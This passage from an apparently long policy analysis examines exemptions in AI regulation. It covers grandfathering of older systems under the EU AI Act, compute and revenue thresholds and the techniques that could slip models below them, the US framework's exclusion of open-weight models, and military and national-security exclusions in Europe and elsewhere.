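| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Must comply by 2 December 2026 |
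| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |

The exemption for high-risk systems is the broadest. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a supplier qualifies if it has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the duties start. It can then sell more units without meeting those duties, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant design change, the system must meet all the high-risk requirements and undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check that it does. As adopted in 2024, Article 111 gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, but it set no final date for most others.

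The meaning of "significant change" is not obvious. The Act's preamble equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the supplier did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of what its supplier planned. Suppliers and regulators could argue about whether software updates count as significant changes, much as utilities and the EPA argued about turbine blades.

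Under the rule on marking AI-generated content, systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 must comply at once, while older systems have until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Commission and the Council had wanted to give older systems six months and the Parliament three, and they settled on four. Suppliers of older systems gain only a brief advantage, since everyone will have the same duty by the end of the year.

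The postponement of the high-risk duties mainly benefits suppliers that launch or redesign a system between the old date and the new one, because the original dates already exempted unchanged systems that were on the market. Suppose compliance costs €300,000 a year and a supplier launches a hiring system in December 2026. It saves €300,000 by December 2027, when the duties begin. If it then sells the same design for another five years, the exemption saves it a further €1.5 million. A start-up can benefit as much as an established company, but a competitor that launches in January 2028 must pay from the start. A company that prepared for the original date gains little, because it has already spent much of the money. Job applicants and others affected by these systems have to wait longer for the protections, and may never get them if the system is exempt.

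There was a case for waiting, because companies needed technical standards to tell them how to comply. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for systems used on their own and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. Finishing the standards early could have brought the duties forward, so companies that helped to write them would have had a reason to work slowly. The Council and the Parliament both rejected the link to standards, and the final law starts the duties on the two latest dates proposed. This removes the incentive to work slowly, though companies may hope that legislators will postpone the duties again.

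### Whether AI systems will outlast the rules like coal plants

The high-risk duties have not started, so nobody can yet measure whether suppliers are keeping old AI systems in use to avoid them. The coal example suggests they might do so when the duties would cost more than a new system would gain them. The coal company kept its old plant because the new one would save $20 million a year but need $25 million of controls. If the new plant had saved $200 million, the exemption would not have affected the decision. Leading AI developers replace their main models within months, and the new models are often so much better that the cost of safety duties is unlikely to stop them.

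Evidence from cars also suggests that the problem is smaller when products have short lives. Stavins describes a study of emission standards that applied to new American cars from 1981. The standards made new cars more expensive and cut sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years, so people kept their old cars for longer. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher for the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Within six years, though, emissions of both were lower than they would have been. For the most advanced AI models, any such effect would probably be even shorter.

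Specialised AI systems may last much longer. An employer that has connected a hiring system to its other software and trained staff on it will not want to switch every few months. The supplier can also sell an exempt design to any number of new customers, whereas a boiler can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. Coal companies had little chance to start building before the 1978 cut-off, because a boiler takes years to plan, but AI suppliers have known the new dates since July 2026, and each needs to put only one unit on the market in time.

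Whether an old AI system is more dangerous than its replacement depends on the kind of risk. An old hiring system may make more mistakes than its replacement, much as an old boiler pollutes more than one with a scrubber. But an older general-purpose model is usually less capable, so it is less useful to someone planning a cyberattack, even if its safeguards are weaker. For that kind of risk, keeping an old model in use could be safer than replacing it.

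Software companies update their products far more often than utilities rebuild boilers, so many of their exemptions may end quickly. But a supplier could also put off improvements to keep its exemption, as coal plant owners seem to have done with capital spending. In the worst case, a supplier would delay correcting a system that wrongly rejects qualified applicants. Bushnell and Wolfram found no loss of fuel efficiency at the coal plants, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a utility has a reason to keep its boilers efficient because it pays for the fuel, while the supplier of a hiring system does not suffer the loss when an applicant is denied a job.

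Developers can also build new products from old models, which has no close equivalent among coal plants. For example, a company might take a general-purpose model released in early 2025, train it further on medical records and sell the result in 2027. If regulators treated the result as the old model, they would extend the exemption to products that did not exist when the law was made, but if they treated every derivative as a new model, a small adjustment could trigger the full set of duties. The rule for high-risk systems partly avoids this problem because it exempts a particular type and model of system, so a new hiring system should not become exempt just because it runs on an old model. For general-purpose models, the question matters only until August 2027, when the older ones must comply too.

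## Size thresholds and the exclusion of open-weight models

A size threshold exempts a developer's new models as well as its old ones for as long as the developer stays below it, whereas grandfathering exempts only products that reached the market before a cutoff date.

### Why frontier AI laws use compute and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York.

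Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable and a developer can calculate it before training starts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe it as a simple but imprecise way to identify models that may be dangerous. At the end of 2024, they found about 20 models above 10^25 operations and none known to be above 10^26, so the choice between those thresholds determined whether a law covered any developer.

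Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it shows whether a company can afford the duties. California's first attempt at a frontier law, Senate Bill 1047, set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the computation threshold and reserved the heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

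| Law | Line | Developer just below | Developer just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | The same, plus model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| California SB 53, compute line | 10^26 operations | No frontier duties | A public report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
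| California SB 53, revenue line | $500 million a year, for developers above the compute line | The duties in the row above | The same, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations, then $500 million a year | Lighter duties for developers above the compute line only | The heaviest duties for developers above both lines |

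In California, a start-up with little revenue can train one of the largest models in the world and still avoid the heavier duties. A company can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting into subsidiaries, because the law counts the revenue of all its affiliates. The European threshold is less certain, because it creates only a presumption and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

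### The incentive to stay below a line

Suppose that the duties that apply above the revenue threshold cost a developer $15 million a year, and that it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before paying for them. It needs another $75 million of revenue to cover that cost. At $499 million in revenue, its profit is $99.8 million. At $510 million, its profit would be $102 million without the duties but is $87 million with them. Its profit does not return to $99.8 million until revenue reaches $574 million.

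A company growing 3% a year would take almost five years to go from $499 million to $574 million in revenue, so it might well turn down business to stay small. A company growing 50% a year would pass through that range in a few months. It might move a contract from December to January to delay the duties by a year, but it would be unlikely to give up its growth. Since successful AI developers tend to grow quickly, the revenue threshold probably distorts their decisions less than it would in a mature industry.

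The compute threshold is easier to stay under because a developer chooses the size of its training run. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by 5% and lose very little performance.

The best-known evidence that companies respond to size thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that many French firms had 49 employees between 1995 and 2007 and far fewer had 50. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching". They estimated that the extra laws cost an affected firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, the loss to the whole economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall freely, and 1.3% if they could. Other official records show a smaller cluster, so some firms may have reported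 49 employees while employing more.

AI has too few frontier developers for a similar cluster to show up in statistics. But under-reporting could be a problem here too, since a regulator usually has to rely on the developer's own count of its compute.

### Ways round a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four kinds of techniques that make a model more capable without a matching increase in training compute. Developers already use these techniques for ordinary commercial reasons. The researchers show that the techniques could also take a model outside a law's scope, but do not claim that any developer has used them for that purpose.

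Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and his successor later rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. A new model trained with the same total would exceed the threshold, but the fine-tuned one might not. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning begins to improve performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, when it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, so they recommend counting it above 15%. Under that rule, the model in this example would be covered because its fine-tuning used 22% of the original compute.

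That repair leaves a smaller gap. A developer could start with a model at 9.5 × 10^25, add 14%, and finish at about 1.08 × 10^26, and the addition would not count. SB 53 avoids this by counting all of a developer's fine-tuning and other later training. The vetoed bill set a separate threshold instead, which covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

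A developer can also reuse one model to train another, for example through knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a model distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations might match one that needed 2 × 10^26 from scratch. They suggest that regulators account for the saving when they calculate the compute of a model trained through reuse. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so a regulator that multiplied every distilled model's compute by ten would also cover models that had saved much less, many of them perhaps from small companies that used distillation because it was cheap.

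With model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, which saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the operations needed to train from scratch. Even the smallest saving would reduce a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.6 × 10^25, below the American threshold. Here too, the proposed fix is to adjust the count for the saving.

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers questions, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. Neither the AI Act nor the 2023 order counted this. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of compute per answer usually cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times that amount can cut it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The developer pays for the extra compute on every answer, which is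 unattractive for a product with millions of users but might be acceptable for a few valuable tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to count this compute as well, but that would be hard to do. When a customer runs the model on its own computers, the customer decides how much compute to use, so the developer cannot know the figure in advance.

These estimates are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. An alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. An early draft of the vetoed California bill covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but legislators removed this language. A performance test is harder to evade, although a developer may not know whether the law covers a model until after paying to train it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute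 threshold and use benchmarks alongside it.

### Choosing a threshold

In the month of his veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders in California to advise the state on AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They accept that thresholds are imperfect but think most laws need them. They advise deciding what a duty should achieve before choosing the measure, which could be the cost of computation or the number of people who use a model. They also want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself, not just raise or lower the threshold.

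This suggests setting different thresholds for different duties. A compute threshold makes sense for a duty to test a model before release, because the model has no users to count yet. For a duty to report incidents, the number of users may be a better measure, since a modest model with 100 million users can harm more people than a powerful one with a thousand.

The advice about replacing the measure already looks sound. Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. It has about 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the family of models it belongs to on up to 18 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, not counting later refinements. That is about a third of the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the Californian one.

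People also disagree about whom a size threshold helps. Supporters say it protects small companies, for which a fixed cost is a larger share of revenue. An exemption spares a small developer a cost that might have ruined it, but gives it almost no advantage over the largest companies, because a duty that costs $15 million a year takes less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion. Companies just over the threshold lose the most. The public may not gain much either if the duties are light even for the few companies they cover, and in that case the threshold matters less than what the duties require.

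### The American testing framework and open-weight models

Lawmakers and officials can also exempt a model because of how its developer releases it. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the most popular open models come from China, and that experts believe open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

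In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order on government review of frontier models but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he signed on 2 June was narrower (Mitchell, 2026; SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*).

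*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit, and it doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

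Officials introduced that distinction two months later, on 4 August, when they showed companies a framework for carrying out the order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model had to be closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. This is a scope exclusion, and it is unusually hidden because the administration did not publish the framework.

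A closed developer that takes part must limit its own employees' access to the model during the review, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. It can decline, but may face pressure if it does. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security. The exclusion therefore spares open developers some cost and delay, and possibly some pressure.

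The exclusion of open-weight models gives closed developers little reason to change how they release their models. A company that released the weights of its best model to avoid a 30-day review would also let competitors run that model without paying for it.

Smaller developers had a different complaint. The framework seemed likely to leave out many companies with less advanced models, and those that officials had not invited did not know what it contained. Nolan (2026) reports that critics warned Washington may be deciding who gets a head start. Exemption from a safety law ordinarily saves a company money, but exemption from this framework may also deprive it of early contact with officials and knowledge of what they will want next.

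### Who wanted the exclusion

In late July, about a week before the meeting, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) described an industry campaign for open models. Sacks publicly supported them, as did Nvidia, which gains from any model that creates demand for its chips. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries that week. Anthropic was the most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer cannot recall or update an open model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

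The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the administration had its own reasons. Tech Brew suggests that the administration wanted American companies to build more open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones, and quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that officials seemed to fear a few dominant closed developers more than Chinese competition. Without the government's internal drafts, we can't tell how much the lobbying campaign changed.

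The strength of the case for open models does not depend on who makes it. In an industry letter it published in August, Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers lose control of open models and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. It adds that if everyone relied on a few closed models, a failure in one of them would do more damage. These are good reasons not to ban open models, but weaker reasons to exempt them from a test, since a developer can test a model before publishing it.

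In *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that users will modify an open model in thousands of ways after its release, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days and give people false confidence. He adds that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies, which can absorb months of legal costs. He would rather test the systems that people build from open models, especially those that can access networks and run code.

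Oktenli's point about modification is only partly convincing. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning usually does little to increase a model's general abilities, although it can improve narrow ones considerably. Testers could therefore learn much about what later versions will be able to do by examining the original with its safeguards removed. Modified versions might still do better at particular cyber tasks, so the test would show only the minimum they can do. Because nobody can withdraw an open model, the weeks before release are the last chance to act on a bad result. Oktenli's point about cost is stronger against mandatory review than against voluntary review.

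The exclusion also covers Chinese models, which complicates the argument. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls the exclusion a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exclusion came weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled leading American ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion could boost Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, replied that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. He is probably right that Chinese developers would not have taken part. But American developers of open models might have, so his point does not explain why officials excluded them too.

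### The plan to include open models

Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the voluntary framework. On 12 August WIRED reported a firmer plan, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026). Open models would join the framework once they became as capable as the most advanced closed ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. WIRED's sources expected the change within months.

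The administration does not appear to have announced it since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish. An open developer therefore cannot look up how capable its next model would have to be for the government to want to see it.

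The White House has meanwhile turned to a separate, voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories include Nvidia and OpenAI, which both publish open-weight models, but no Chinese company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

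The government can also download any open model after release and test it without the developer's help. This testing would come too late to stop a dangerous release, but it could warn people who need to defend themselves. The federal centre that evaluates AI models is currently poorly equipped to do this. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research.

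The EU's exemption for open-source models is narrower because it lifts only the duties to prepare technical documentation and to inform businesses that build on the model. Those businesses can examine the model themselves, so they lose less from the exemption than they would with a closed model. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and the provider then has the same duties as a closed developer. This also applies to Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. The American plan would also end the exclusion for the most capable open models, but it would measure their cyber abilities instead of their compute, and their developers could still refuse the test.

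## How governments exempt their own military and security uses

In the disputes described so far, companies sought exemptions and governments decided whether to grant them. With military and security uses, the government that writes the rule also uses the product. An army that wants to avoid an AI law doesn't need to hire lobbyists, because it can seek an exemption through its own government, which helps write the law.

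European Union member states negotiate laws through the Council, after each settles its position among its own ministries. In the AI Act talks, Germany wanted looser limits on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. It also wanted more exemptions for policing, asylum and border control. AlgorithmWatch's *How the German government decided not to protect people* traces both demands to the interior ministry, citing sources in the government and parliament.

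Police officers lobbied as well. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in European policing and border control, describes an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board. According to a document Statewatch obtained, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", including exceptions for law enforcement. The document may overstate the group's success. But the board does not publish its minutes, so the people the police might monitor had little chance to answer its arguments.

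### How the European exclusion grew

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Later that year Slovenia, which held the Council's presidency, drafted a compromise that added national security to the exclusion. This widened it considerably, because national security includes domestic intelligence work, which is much closer to ordinary policing than war is.

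The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which seven other organisations endorsed, objected that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. It cited Pegasus, mobile-phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally a national-security product but that police forces allegedly also used and abused. The paper also found the military exclusion unclear, asking, for example, whether peacekeepers who use facial recognition on a humanitarian mission have a "military purpose". It proposed limiting the exclusion to military operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy and keeping national-security uses subject to EU law, but the final Act does neither.

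*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) is the best record of the later negotiations. It draws on an analysis by journalists at Investigate Europe of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the armed forces. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Council adopted its position the same day, with exemptions for military, defence and national-security uses.

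| Governments | What they wanted | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| France, later backed by Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria | An exclusion for national-security uses by any authority | The exclusion, which also covers private companies |
| France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary | More crimes for which police may use live facial recognition | A list of 16 crimes; several governments had wanted dozens more |
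| Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland | No complete ban on predictive policing | A ban only on predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia | No wider bans that would bind the police | A ban on emotion recognition only at work and in education |

The first of these results matters most because it means none of the Act applies. Under the others, the Act still covers police systems, and many must meet conditions such as court authorisation, registration in a European database and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

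The documents show what governments asked for, but they don't prove that France caused the outcome. Slovenia's draft included a national-security exclusion about a year before France insisted on keeping one, and at least eight other governments agreed with France. France may mainly have stopped the Parliament from narrowing an exclusion that most governments wanted anyway.

Governments wanted the military and security exclusion to preserve their own freedom of action, so giving every developer the same duties would not have removed the pressure for it. The exclusion is open to all suppliers on the same terms, so it gives none of them an advantage over a direct rival.

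### What the final wording covers

The final text of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves national governments' powers over national security untouched, whatever type of organisation they entrust with the work. This follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

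The word "exclusively" narrows the EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security uses. If a company offers a facial-recognition system to both the police and an intelligence service, it has to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) use this example and call the system "dual use". The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so a product can lose it later if it is sold or used for another purpose.

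The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers both an intelligence service and a private company that the service hires to watch a public square. An agency may also buy a civilian product and modify it for security work without bringing that work under the Act.

According to the Commission, the Act still covers police when they investigate crimes or protect public security, and it also covers the EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex. On this reading, police who monitor a protest to keep order are doing law enforcement, so Maggiore and colleagues would be too broad in warning that police with national-security concerns could now freely use AI to watch climate protests. The Act would not apply to an intelligence service monitoring the same protest if the service could show a national-security purpose. The Commission's guidelines are not binding,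 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means.

### One product for a hospital and a defence ministry

Suppose a company develops a triage system, which ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need treatment. It plans to sell the system to a public hospital and a defence ministry. The AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, and its duties for such systems start in December 2027.

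The company has no duties under the Act while it tests the system in its laboratory, because the Act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover trials in real-world conditions, so a trial on patients would have to follow the Act's rules for such testing.

When the company sells the system to the hospital, it must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, explain how the system works and design it so that staff can oversee it. The hospital must follow the company's instructions and oversee the system. As a public body, it must also assess how the system could affect patients' fundamental rights.

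The company then sells the same system to the defence ministry. The company's duties don't change, because the product still has a civilian purpose. The ministry has no duties under the Act when it uses the system in a military field hospital. The product it receives meets the civilian requirements, but the ministry doesn't have to assign anyone to oversee the rankings.

If the company instead builds a separate version for the ministry alone, the Act does not apply to either of them for that version. But the ministry might lend it to a civilian hospital after a flood. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, even temporary civilian or humanitarian use brings the system under the Act, and whoever uses it for that purpose must make sure it complies. This could be hard in an emergency, because the company never had to prepare the necessary documents.

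Suppose compliance costs the company €300,000 a year and maintaining a separate military version would cost €500,000. The company must pay the €300,000 anyway to sell to the hospital, so the separate version would add €500,000 and save nothing. The company would build it only if the ministry needed something the civilian version could not do. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, likewise doubts that building systems solely for national security to avoid the Act would be profitable. One compliant system can serve both markets, so Recital 24 doesn't require separate ones, although she writes that companies supplying both will have to develop at least two types. A company that sells only to security agencies gains more from the exclusion because it saves the full €300,000.

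The triage system might run on a general-purpose model the company also developed. The second part of Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the Act's exclusions for research mention "AI systems or AI models". On this wording, the company keeps its duties for a general-purpose model it sells to civilians, even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model trained only for a defence ministry, but the clause on national powers would probably exclude it.

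### The conflict with the Court of Justice

In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* on national laws that made telecoms and internet companies keep data about their customers. It rejected the governments' argument that EU law did not apply because the data served national security. The Court held that the national security exception covers only what a state does itself, and that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates.

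Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this ruling because it excludes private companies as well. She points out that in 2021 governments had tried to add an almost identical clause to a proposed privacy regulation. The EU treaties take precedence over the AI Act, so the Court could interpret the exclusion narrowly or refuse to apply part of it.

The governments have a reasonable defence. In 2020 the Court was deciding the scope of an existing privacy law that already regulated the companies. In the AI Act, legislators chose to leave companies out when they work only on national security, and they don't have to regulate every activity they could. Even if the exclusion survives, data-protection law will still apply to many of the same systems, such as an agency's AI system that processes personal data an internet provider originally collected.

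A court would also have to separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. EU law also defines public security by reference to the fundamental interests of society, and the Court distinguishes the two mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. Later, in *SpaceNet*, it required a threat to national security to be "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state could order companies to retain everyone's data.

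A supplier cannot apply such a test when it sells the product, though a judge can apply it after the event. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law notes that developers won't build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. Investigating a drug gang is usually police work, while a bomb threat may concern national security.

Governments have sometimes applied the term "national security" very broadly, even to welfare systems. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes BOSCO, a Spanish system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. A civil-society group asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on grounds of national security. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered access, but only in 2025. Serbia's government also cited national security when it refused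 to let the country's equality commissioner see an algorithm used in social services.

Both systems predate the AI Act, and Serbia is not an EU member, so these cases show that governments will cite national security to keep an algorithm secret, which isn't quite the same as citing it to escape safety duties. Prabu and Wisniak, of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also discuss Hungary, where authorities used live facial recognition against people at banned Pride events. They think this may breach the Act, but Hungary had not relied on the national-security exclusion.

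### Other countries and the Council of Europe

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, was drafting a treaty on AI. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) reported that negotiators of both texts were considering the same exclusions. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024.

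| Regime | Binding AI rules for civilian uses | Military and security uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for developers and users | Excluded if the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that join | Under Article 3(2), states need not apply it to activities that protect national security; national defence is outside it |
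| South Korea | Yes, under the AI Framework Act | Excluded if the AI serves only defence or national security |
| Japan | No enforceable duties in its general AI law | No exclusion needed to escape penalties |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | The defence ministry sets its own rules |
| United States | State laws; federal testing is voluntary | Security agencies follow internal rules |

The convention's exclusion is less absolute than the EU's. A government may apply the convention to its intelligence services, and if it doesn't, it must still respect its other human-rights obligations. For European governments, these include the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security.

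Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined AI rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They found that similar exclusions for defence and security "recur across the sample", but did not count them. Governments often leave their rules for military AI unpublished, so the researchers could not tell a secret rule from no rule and limited their findings to civilian AI.

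They also found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to have their general-purpose models evaluated. In much of the sample, then, exempting an army from civilian AI rules frees it from few binding duties. The exemption matters more in the EU, and it will matter more elsewhere if governments replace voluntary guidance with enforceable duties.

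The United States relies mostly on rules that the executive branch writes for itself. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes these rules as of early 2025. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. The intelligence agencies have had an ethics framework since 2020. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, along with a framework that prohibited a few uses, including some connected with launching nuclear weapons. The framework permitted a longer list of "high-impact" uses under closer oversight and required agencies to assess risks before deploying a system. A classified annex dealt with the most sensitive matters.

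These rules are stricter in some respects than what federal law requires of civilian developers, but a president or an agency head can change most of them without a vote in Congress. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on civilian AI by the time the Atlantic Council wrote, and any of the security rules may have changed since. Congress has also set a few requirements. For example, the defence authorisation act for 2024 required the Defense Department to create a process for checking that it uses AI responsibly.

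### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Secrecy is the most practical reason to exempt security agencies. If an intelligence service had to publish how it trained a system, a hostile government might learn what the service was looking for and how to avoid detection. A civilian regulator may also lack inspectors with the necessary security clearance.

The AI Act requires police and border authorities to register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that regulators can see but the public cannot. Legislators could have created something similar for intelligence services, with a few inspectors who hold security clearance. The need for secrecy therefore justifies confidential oversight, but it is a weaker reason to have no outside oversight.

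The constitutional argument is stronger. EU governments kept national security for themselves when they agreed the treaties, and many would not have accepted a law that let the EU regulate their intelligence agencies. The same argument helps explain why the exclusion covers private companies. Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems alone. An exclusion that covered only systems they built themselves would be of little use to them, especially in smaller countries.

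The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law replies that the Act mostly sets basic product standards, not security policy. A government whose software must be accurate and secure can still decide whom to watch. This argument is convincing for the product requirements, which a careful agency would want its suppliers to meet anyway. It is less convincing for the Act's prohibitions, such as those on certain kinds of facial recognition, because these limit what a security service may do.

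Supporters of the exclusion also point to separate rules for the military. Recital 24 calls public international law a more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military uses. But the laws of war mostly don't cover an intelligence service's analysis of phone records at home. For national security, Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by operational needs and each country's own rules, which outsiders often cannot read.

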